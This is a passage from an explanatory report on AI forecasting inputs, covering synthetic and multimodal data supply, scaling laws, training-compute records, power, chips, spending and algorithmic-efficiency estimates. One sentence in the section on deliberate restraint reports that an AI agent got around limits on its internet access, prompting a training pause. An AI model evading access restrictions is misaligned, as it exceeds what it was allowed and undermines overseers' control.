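Models can write text far faster than people can. OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024. It is less clear whether that text can replace human writing as training data. When researchers repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier models, the later models' output became more uniform and less realistic, a failure known as model collapse. Mixing in human text reduced the problem. Synthetic data has worked best where software can check it, as in mathematics, programming and games. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned board games entirely by playing against itself.

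Epoch AI estimated how much compute it might take to replace human text entirely with model-generated text. Suppose a developer has a model with N parameters and wants to train a successor with ten times the compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, the successor has √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters, so training it takes 6 × 3.2 × N, or about 19N, FLOP per token. Generating a token with the old model normally takes 2N FLOP. Epoch AI's earlier work suggested that using ten times as much compute for step-by-step reasoning improves a model's answers by about as much as ten times the training compute. Generating text good enough for the successor would then take 20N FLOP per token, nearly the same as training on it, so the total compute needed would roughly double. If compute grows fourfold every year, that doubling delays a forecast by only six months.

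The calculation assumes that better answers to questions amount to better training text across all subjects. Epoch AI called the idea very speculative and had not seen anyone apply it to the pretraining of a frontier model. It left synthetic data out of its supply estimate. It also expected the gains to level off where nobody can reliably tell good output from bad. Reinforcement learning also depends on checkable answers, so its growth relieves the shortage of text mainly in subjects where software can already check the answers.

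### Converting pictures into tokens

Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. The video figure comes mostly from YouTube, which has about 14 billion videos averaging just over ten minutes. To add these to a stock of text, Epoch AI had to decide how many text tokens one picture is worth, a number that varies widely between existing systems.

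In an early study of scaling beyond text, Henighan and colleagues (2020) estimated that a 32-by-32-pixel image adds as much information to its description as two or three words. At the other extreme, the multimodal model Chameleon-34B encodes a larger image as 1,024 tokens. Other encoders fall in between, but their tokens carry different amounts of information from text tokens. One encoder turns an image into 256 tokens, each chosen from a dictionary of 2^18 entries. A text dictionary typically has 2^16 entries, so each image token carries 18 bits and each text token 16, which makes the image equivalent to 256 × 18/16, or about 290, text tokens. Another encoder uses 32 tokens from a dictionary of 2^11 entries, equivalent to 32 × 11/16, or 22, text tokens.

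Epoch AI estimated 2 to 290 tokens per image, with 22 as its central guess, and used the same range for each second of video. It called these rates extremely rough. The table applies several of them to the combined 20 trillion images and seconds of video.

| Basis for the conversion | Tokens per image or second of video | Total visual supply |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 2 | 40 trillion |
| Economical encoder (central guess) | 22 | 440 trillion |
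| OpenAI's charge for an image in GPT-4o, June 2024 | 255 | 5.1 quadrillion |
| Upper bound | 290 | 5.8 quadrillion |
| Chameleon-34B | 1,024 | 20.5 quadrillion |

The lower bound would make images and video a minor supplement to text, while the upper bound would make them more than ten times as plentiful as text. Audio adds less data at the central rates. Epoch AI estimates the supply of audio at 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

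According to Epoch AI, adding data other than text could plausibly triple the supply. Its central figures imply roughly a doubling, with about 500 trillion tokens of text, 440 trillion of images and video, and up to 100 trillion of audio. Under the Chinchilla rule, compute grows with the square of the data, so doubling the data allows a training run four times larger and tripling it allows one nine times larger. If compute grows fourfold a year, doubling the data delays the data limit by 12 months and tripling it by 19, a small difference for forecasting dates.

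After allowing for quality, repetition and growth of the internet, Epoch AI arrived at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens by 2030. It explains the high end with an example. Take 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, which makes 6 quadrillion. Double that for growth by 2030, discard 80% as too poor, and train on the rest ten times:

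6 quadrillion × 2 × 0.2 × 10 = 24 quadrillion

Every factor in this example is generous, and ten passes over the data is twice what Villalobos and colleagues allow. The resulting limits on training runs range from 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a gap that would take nearly six years to cross if training compute grew fourfold each year. Epoch AI expected electricity and chips to run short before data did, so only the low end of its range would affect a forecast for 2030.

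Villalobos and colleagues, who also worked with Epoch AI, estimated that images could supply the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens and video 1,350 trillion. That is about four times Epoch AI's central figure, yet they concluded that visual data could not prevent a shortage. The disagreement shows that any single token-equivalent estimate is a weak basis for a forecast.

### Whether other data follow the same laws

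Counting pictures as tokens also assumes that models improve predictably with visual data. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) tested this on 457 models in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*. Each model learned from images and text together from the start, whereas many multimodal systems combine a language model and a vision model that were first trained separately. The models had between 0.3 and 4 billion active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. Their training data was 45% captioned images, 45% documents that mix pictures with text, and 10% plain text.

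The loss formula for text also fitted these models, with similar exponents of 0.301 for model size and 0.335 for data. Loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.049, compared with −0.048 for GPT-3, so ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. The same increase cut loss by 13% for captions, 10% for mixed documents and 9% for plain text. All these figures measure how well the models predicted text, including text that accompanied an image, because the models didn't predict images.

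Some of the models fed pieces of each image straight into the main network, while others passed them through a separate vision network first. Both designs reached about the same loss for the same compute, but models with a separate vision network needed more parameters. The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.636 with a separate vision network and 0.526 without one, so planning a model's size requires knowing which design it will use. The data mixture affected the exponent less. For models without a separate vision network, it ranged from 0.518 to 0.582 depending on the proportions of captions, mixed documents and text.

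Models that generate images or video appear to need more data than language models do. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained single networks both to predict text and to generate images, and found that vision needed significantly more data than language. *HunyuanVideo* (2024), which describes a video generator from the Chinese company Tencent, provides similar evidence. Its team fitted scaling laws to choose a model size, and found that ten times the compute called for a model 2.3 times as large and 4.3 times as much video. They chose 13 billion parameters, partly because of running costs. Their fit covers only the first stage of video training, and the models in it had already been trained on images.

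Scaling laws for video are also easy to get wrong. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) started from a law commonly used for language models, but the forecasts depended on two training settings, the learning rate and the batch size (how much data the model processes between adjustments). The researchers had to find good values for both at each scale before they could predict the best model size accurately. They described such research on video as virtually nonexistent at the time.

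Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report another set of exponents in *More Than Seeing*, based on sparse models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. They fitted plain text separately from text that accompanied images, as did *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026). The table uses exponents from several experiments to show how much more data a thousandfold increase in compute would require.

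| Experiment | What the models predict | Extra data for 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Text | 32 times |
| Shukor and colleagues, ordinary models | Text, given text and images | 26 times |
| Shukor and colleagues, sparse models | Text, given text and images | 93 times |
| Wu and colleagues, sparse models | Plain text | 11 to 18 times |
| *HunyuanVideo* | Video | 77 times |

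Loss also declines regularly with scale on data other than text, but the recommended balance between model size and data changes. After a thousandfold increase in compute, a developer who now trains on 15 trillion tokens would need about 480 trillion if the Chinchilla rule held, or 1.4 quadrillion if the results from the sparse models of Shukor and colleagues applied. Results from the two sets of sparse models differ on whether data should grow faster or slower than model size. The two sets also differ in their data, fitting methods and training targets, and all the models are small by current standards, so none of these figures can reliably predict when frontier developers will run short of data.

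Different kinds of data can also interfere with each other during training. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) reviews earlier work in which ordinary models trained on several kinds of data relied too heavily on text. Sparse models reduced the interference by sending text and images to different groups of parameters. By contrast, according to Villalobos and colleagues, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023) found some synergy when training on an even mix of text and other data.

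Tong and colleagues trace part of the interference to captions. They compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models trained on the same text plus about 520 billion multimodal tokens. Models trained with uncaptioned video predicted ordinary web text as well as the text-only model, or slightly better, while those trained with captioned images predicted it less well. The decline was larger when the captions' language differed more from web text, which suggests that the wording did more harm than the images.

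### A quadrillion pixels of satellite imagery

A model that monitors the whole planet would learn mainly from overhead images, which differ from web photographs. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (Wickrema, Mace and colleagues, 2025) studies how such models scale. The researchers, at the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, assembled the largest training dataset of its kind, with over a million commercial satellite images and more than 10^15 pixels. The images have resolutions of 0.3 to 1.2 metres and cover most of the world outside the United States.

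The collection's quadrillion pixels amount to fewer tokens than the 15 trillion that language models were already training on in 2024. They divide into about 4 billion squares of 512 by 512 pixels, which make 88 billion tokens at Epoch AI's central rate of 22 tokens per image and about 4 trillion at Chameleon's rate of 1,024.

To measure the value of more data, Wickrema and colleagues trained a network with 1.8 billion parameters on six subsets of increasing size. They hid parts of each image and scored the network on how well it filled them in. Each subset covered a balanced range of places, seasons and types of land, and each larger subset contained all the smaller ones.

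Three of the six runs got stuck early at a high loss. The other three followed a power law with an exponent of 0.03, so ten times as many images lowered the loss by about 7%. The power law fits well without the failed runs (R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) but poorly with them (0.18). A straight line often fits three points well, so this is weak evidence for a law. The paper also gives the largest subset as 100,000 images in one place and 1 million in another. If the smaller number is right, the curve is based on less than a tenth of the quadrillion pixels.

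The team then varied model size from 86 million to 1.8 billion parameters, keeping the data and the number of training steps fixed. The loss curves were almost indistinguishable. Wickrema and colleagues interpret this to mean that data was the limit. In the loss formula, this would mean that the penalty for limited data is so large that reducing the penalty for limited model size barely changes the loss.

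Wickrema and colleagues also suggest that the result may simply reflect how the models were trained. All of them trained for the same number of steps, so the larger models saw fewer tokens per parameter, and the training schedule may have suited the smaller ones better. Kaplan and colleagues had already drawn a wrong conclusion about text because of an unsuitable schedule. Wickrema and colleagues recommend a fairer test that gives larger models proportionately more training.

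Overhead images may also contain less to learn. At a given resolution, a scene shows a limited variety of objects, and image size limits the context a model can use. More images of the same kind would then help little, however large the model. Wickrema and colleagues therefore advise developers to add variety, such as radar, other wavelengths and repeated views over time. On balance, their results suggest that data is the limit rather than model size, but they can't separate a shortage of images from a shortage of new information in them. They measured only the loss on held-out images and left open how much a lower loss improves practical tasks such as mapping floods.

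### Reasoning or only perception

Most of the capability thresholds that forecasters try to date, such as an automated coder, depend far more on reasoning than on vision. Tong and colleagues argue that visual data should help with both. They say that text leaves out much of the world's physics, geometry and causality, and that good text is running out while visual data is plentiful. If they are right, a model trained on enough video should learn things that it could not learn from any amount of text.

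Wu and colleagues ran the cleanest test, training a pair of models at each of six sizes. Both models in a pair trained on the same captions and documents in the same order, but for one of them, blank padding replaced every image. Any difference between the two therefore came from the images.

The images made almost no difference on plain text. Paired models had losses within 0.13% of each other, and their average scores on 15 text benchmarks, including mathematics, logic and coding, rose together as the models grew. Models with access to the images did better on the accompanying text, and their advantage grew with compute. Blanking out the images raised the loss by about 3.5% at the smallest compute budget and 8% at the largest. Some of this gap comes from having the image available when predicting its caption.

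Wu and colleagues also gave the models spatial problems described only in words. The largest model trained with images kept an advantage in locating objects, navigation and planning sequences of moves. Gains in geometry, spatial relations and physical common sense were less consistent. Training with images can therefore improve some reasoning on text-only problems, but the benefit in these experiments was narrow.

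This weakens the case for adding images and video to the supply of text. The models that saw real images did not become better at predicting plain text, as they should have if a visual token could stand in for a text token. For a forecast of an automated coder, the 440 trillion visual tokens in Epoch AI's central estimate may be worth much less than the same number of text tokens. They matter more in a forecast about robots or the monitoring of crops and ports. However, the experiment was small. Its largest model had 3 billion active parameters, and less than a quarter of its training tokens came from multimodal data. Wu and colleagues warn that they have not shown that the trends would hold in repeated runs or at larger scales.

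Tong and colleagues found broadly similar results for language. Their models trained on video predicted familiar web text as well as the text-only model did, but all the multimodal mixtures did slightly worse on a private collection of notes that was less like the training text. The gain was clearer in predicting the physical world. Given a camera view and a movement, which could be described in words, the model could generate the next view. It learned this mainly from general data such as ordinary video and needed few recordings of navigation. This ability goes beyond recognising objects, because planning involves anticipating the results of actions, but it is still far from the reasoning that a programmer or scientist does.

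There is also evidence that training on text improves models' visual abilities. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) kept visual data fixed at 50 billion tokens and varied the amount of text from zero to 200 billion tokens. With more text, the models became steadily better at answering questions about images and at generating images that matched a description. Even the loss on images generated without any description fell. The models with more text also trained on up to five times as many tokens in total, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from language itself.

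Builders of models for the whole Earth have so far tended to rely on language models for reasoning. *Earth Science Foundation Models*, a survey by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes a move from systems that classify images towards ones that combine several kinds of data with language models and software tools. Google's system, described in *Earth AI* (Bell, Aides and colleagues, 2025), has separate models for imagery, population and the environment. An agent based on Gemini breaks a question into steps, queries these models and assembles an answer. Combining the models gave more accurate predictions than using one kind of data alone. This gain comes from having more relevant information about a place, and could occur even if training on satellite images did not improve Gemini's reasoning.

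## Records of training compute and the limits on its growth

Every date calculated so far depends on an assumed growth rate for training compute. Epoch AI measures that growth with a database of over 3,700 models. Developers publish the training compute of only some models, so many of the figures are estimates.

### Estimating one model's compute

The database's documentation, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, describes two main methods for models whose developers have not reported a figure. The preferred one counts operations with the formula C = 6 × N × D, multiplied by the number of passes if the model read its data more than once. For a sparse model, N includes only the parameters active for each token. The other method starts from the hardware:

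C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the most operations it can perform per second. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a real training run achieves. It is typically 30% to 50%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory and for each other.

The two methods give nearly the same result for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, the size of the largest known datasets in 2024, so the first method gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the training used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilisation the second method gives 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

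When a developer discloses neither the tokens nor the chips used in training, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from test scores. It takes models with known compute, fits an S-shaped curve to their scores on each test, and uses the curves to estimate how much compute would normally produce the undisclosed model's scores. For a study of Chinese models with data from January 2025, Epoch AI filled in 11 missing values this way, including those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method assumes that the undisclosed model is about as efficient as the others. It would fail for GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but would appear to have used more. Researchers also can't use these estimates to test whether compute raises scores, because the method assumes that it does.

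Each entry has a 90% interval, which is a factor of 3 either way when the developer has reported the essentials, 10 when some details are ambiguous, and 31 when the key inputs are mostly guesses. GPT-4 is in the last group because its estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP relies on second-hand reports. Taken literally, its interval runs from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, equivalent to five years of fourfold yearly growth.

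Such errors distort a growth rate less than they distort a single estimate, because they partly cancel across many models, and an error that inflates every entry by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. But a forecast also needs the present level of compute, C₀ in the waiting-time formula, and errors in that value do not cancel. If compute grows fivefold a year, a starting value three times too high makes the forecast about eight months too early, and one 31 times too high makes it more than two years too early.

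### Growth of four to five times a year

Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. A model counts as notable if it is highly cited, sets a record, matters historically or has many users. Compute for frontier models, those among the ten largest when they came out, grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period but only about 4.2-fold a year after a slowdown around 2018. Compute for language models grew much faster at first, 9.5-fold a year from June 2017, because these models started small. Around mid-2020 they caught up with the largest systems of other kinds, and growth slowed to about fivefold a year. A later Epoch AI summary also gives fivefold annual growth for frontier language models since 2020, with an interval of 4 to 6.

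The estimated growth rate depends on which models a researcher includes. The frontier estimate leaves out two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers the estimate for growth since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3.

To check the trend of fourfold growth per year, Epoch AI extended it from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 after training it with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The trend gives 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, and GPT-4's training compute is estimated at 2 × 10^25. For December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra, the trend gives 4 × 10^25, and the estimate for that model is 5 × 10^25. However, the fourfold rate came from data that included those years. With data only up to June 2020, Epoch AI would have found annual growth of 3.2-fold for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models.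 A forecaster at the time could therefore have predicted between 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the end of 2023.

Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute since 2018 to three factors. Each year, developers used 1.69 times as many chips, trained for 1.53 times as long, and used chips that were 1.41 times as fast. Multiplied together, these factors give annual growth of 3.6 times, somewhat less than the 4.2 measured directly, because the records for each factor cover different models. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth and longer runs for about a third.

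### The gap in the record since early 2025

Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is the largest Epoch AI knows of. It fits the earlier trend well, since fourfold annual growth from Gemini Ultra would have reached 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released the model. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that data on closed frontier models after early 2025 is limited.

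A forecast made in late 2026 therefore has to estimate even its starting point by extrapolation. Fivefold growth from Grok 4 would have produced a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, and 2.5-fold growth would have produced half that. If developers concentrated on better algorithms instead, the record may hardly have changed. GPT-5 shows that this is realistic. Test scores can't determine how much compute the largest run used, because better algorithms raise them too.

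Fitting a line to the disclosed models alone would be no safer. If companies keep their largest runs secret, the line will show a slowdown even if there has been none. Fivefold growth for 2026 is therefore an assumption that public evidence neither confirms nor rules out.

### The 2024 projection for 2030

Evidence about chips, electricity and money is easier to find. In 2024 Epoch AI used it to study whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Six more years of growth at that rate would lead to runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible. The table gives its estimate of the largest run each limit would allow. Chips are counted in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI defines as the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

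| Limit | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

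Epoch AI's later report *What will AI look like in 2030?* gives a similar figure of about 10^29 FLOP, on clusters costing over $100 billion. Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in scaling, commissioned the report. Most of the data for checking these projections also comes from Epoch AI, so agreement between the data and the projections is weaker support than agreement with an independent source would be.

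### Electricity and chips

Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first. Training Llama 3.1 405B required 27 megawatts, and a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But it expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

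US data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts in 2024, which Epoch AI expected to reach 90 by 2030. Uses other than AI would take about 60, leaving 30 for AI. The company with the largest share might devote 26% of that, or about 8 gigawatts, to one training run, which is enough but leaves little to spare.

The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, already within the range that Epoch AI gave for a single campus in 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record capacity of a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. If that continues, one site will have 6 gigawatts in about two years.

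Delays in getting power threaten this trend more than the price of electricity does, since powering the chips in 2030 would cost only about 40% as much as the chips. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but power plants recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and new transmission lines take around ten years to build. According to the later Epoch AI report, developers can avoid the grid by using their own gas generators, or solar panels and batteries, and can spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI considers a power shortage unlikely before 2028.

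The same run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents to finish in about five months, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI assumed that a single company could obtain at most about a fifth of the supply, so the world would need around 100 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and that total would have to grow only 1.4-fold a year to reach 100 million by the end of 2030.

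AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that global AI compute would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, which implies about 18 million at the end of 2025. Actual sales were slightly ahead of that. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the main bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, the same two that Epoch AI had identified in 2024.

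### How long a training run can last

A developer that starts a run commits itself to the chips and algorithms it has on that day. Waiting leaves less time before the planned release but allows a start with better tools. Suppose that chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of G each year and that the release date is fixed. A run lasting L years then achieves effective compute proportional to

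L / G^L

which is greatest when

L = 1 / ln(G)

Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much hardware performance. G is then 4.05, and the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the best length. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, it would be less than six months.

Frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and on that trend they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Combined with the lengthening of runs, this gives 4.6-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the historical rate. Once runs stop lengthening, growth will fall to 3.3-fold a year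 unless developers build faster or combine more sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an earlier study from 2025, found slower growth in the leading machines, with a doubling every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year.

Latency, the unavoidable delay in passing signals between chips, sets a more distant limit. Training software updates the model after each batch of data and must finish one batch before it starts the next. Larger batches mean fewer updates, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns per update. Epoch AI considered an example in which an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop connects data centres across the United States. Each update takes at least 0.11 seconds, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million updates. At 60 million tokens per batch, the model trains on 1.4 × 10^16 tokens, which under the Chinchilla rule corresponds to 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Delays inside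 data centres could lower the limit to 3 × 10^30 FLOP, still 15 times the projection for 2030.

### A rising share of the world's chips

World computing capacity is growing more slowly than training compute has. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI notes that signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Meanwhile, the manufacturer Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

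Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This is faster than the recent growth in sales because the surge of 2023 started from a small base. If sales continue to grow 2.5-fold a year, total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too.

Training compute can then grow fivefold a year only if the largest run uses a growing share of the world's chips or lasts longer. The table shows how much the share would have to grow each year if world capacity grew 2.5-fold annually.

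| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in share, if runs lengthen 1.4-fold | Yearly growth in share, if run length stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |
| 4-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 2.5-fold | Share falls | No growth |

About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably in operation at the end of 2025. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, they could perform 2 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. Grok 4's training used only about 0.25% of that amount. A training run could use a larger share, but the developer would have to take chips from other uses or other companies.

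Some growth in training compute could come from reallocating chips a company already has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving customers and research and development. In 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments, and less went to final training runs. If OpenAI had put its entire capacity at the end of 2025 into a single 100-day run, the run would have used about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, or 12 times as much as Grok 4, but left no chips for customers or experiments while it lasted. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would use up that margin in a year and a half.

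The leading laboratories can also take a larger share of the world's supply. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, with shares calculated from the 16 million in operation.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
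| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 38%. The rest went to smaller developers, openly available models, and applications such as selecting posts and advertisements on social media. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share was rising.

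Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's compute together, and their compute continued to grow fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, they would have around 80% within five years. If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, they would reach that share in about three years. Frontier companies' compute can therefore keep growing fast after chip production slows, but only for a few years.

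### Spending

Once the leading laboratories can no longer increase their share of total computing capacity, their compute can grow only as fast as that capacity. Capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, has been rising about 70% a year, and each dollar buys about 30% more computing power than the year before. Together these give 2.2-fold growth a year, close to the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales. Fourfold growth would require spending to triple every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI considers possible, spending would pass $9 trillion in 2029, or 8% to 9% of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate the whole economy dramatically.

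*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training a single model had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 among the models that used the most compute.

Spending had not slowed by late 2026. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' investment for the year at nearly $700 billion, which was still not enough to meet demand for compute. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to a November summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, and its spending was growing fourfold a year.

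Revenue makes these sums easier to justify. In 2024 Epoch AI suggested that a new model earning over $20 billion in its first year might convince investors. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But the hyperscalers were spending nearly all the cash their businesses generated. In June Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings or outside money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) cites Anthropic's expansion as evidence that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That leaves open whether investors would fund several more years of growth at the same rate.

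### Deliberate restraint

Extrapolation also assumes that developers will train larger models whenever they can. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back some training for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which began on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning environments. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By mid-November Epoch AI was testing a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

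A pause of a few weeks delays a trend by about that long and need not change its slope. If the company keeps adding chips, its next run can be larger, so the pause may not cause a lasting delay. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the same quarter as its pause. A lasting limit on the size of runs would have a much larger effect. If developers limited training compute to doubling each year, the 400-fold increase from Grok 4 to the 2030 projection would take more than eight years instead of about four.

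## Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

If training compute grows more slowly, better algorithms have to supply more of the growth in effective compute. Genewein and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, while the *International AI Safety Report* gives a range of two to six times. Researchers estimate algorithmic progress indirectly, by comparing models from different years and working out how much less compute the later ones needed to perform equally well.

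If one developer reaches a certain test score in 2024 with 10^25 FLOP and another reaches it in 2025 with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, training has become four times as efficient at that score. Applying the same factor to a larger training run assumes that the gain is equally large at that scale.

Hernandez and Brown made an early measurement in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. They thought this might greatly understate progress, because such a ratio only makes sense for tasks that the old methods could already do. For other tasks, the old methods might have needed an astronomical amount of compute.

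### Adding time to the scaling law

The figure of three for language models goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and let parameters and data become more valuable each year:

L = A / (N × e^(a × t))^α + B / (D × e^(b × t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are rates of progress. A billion parameters in a later year are equivalent to more than a billion in the reference year, and the same is true of tokens. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b even if actual compute stays the same. The formula has no term for a minimum loss, because the data were too noisy to estimate one.

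The team fitted the constants to about 180 models from 2012 to 2023, using the models' losses on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that did well at predicting the losses of models left out of the fit. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year (1.8 to 5.3).

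This method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. Anson Ho, who led the study, calls that clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He cites researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% interval widened to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. The study covers only pretraining, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

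### Using a capability score

In a later study, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a capability score that combines results from 38 benchmarks, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that the score depends on training compute F as

score = k × ln(F) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data.

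They began by estimating k from models that shared a training recipe and differed in compute. Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute raised the score by about 0.39. They then used this k to calculate b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take

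e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

times as much compute, which makes algorithmic progress sixfold a year.

The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20, which implies a fourfold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies a twentyfold gain. A lower k means that compute explains less of the improvement, so more of it is attributed to algorithms. Across all three model families, including their margins of error, the estimated yearly gain ranges from a factor of 1 (no progress) to 50. The choice of models also affects the result, and the central estimate rose to ninefold when the team tracked the models with the best algorithms for their date instead of those with the highest scores.

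The scores of the most capable models rose by 0.55 a year in total. On these figures, scores would keep rising at a little over half that rate if training compute stopped growing but b kept rising as fast as before.

### Measuring how fast others catch up

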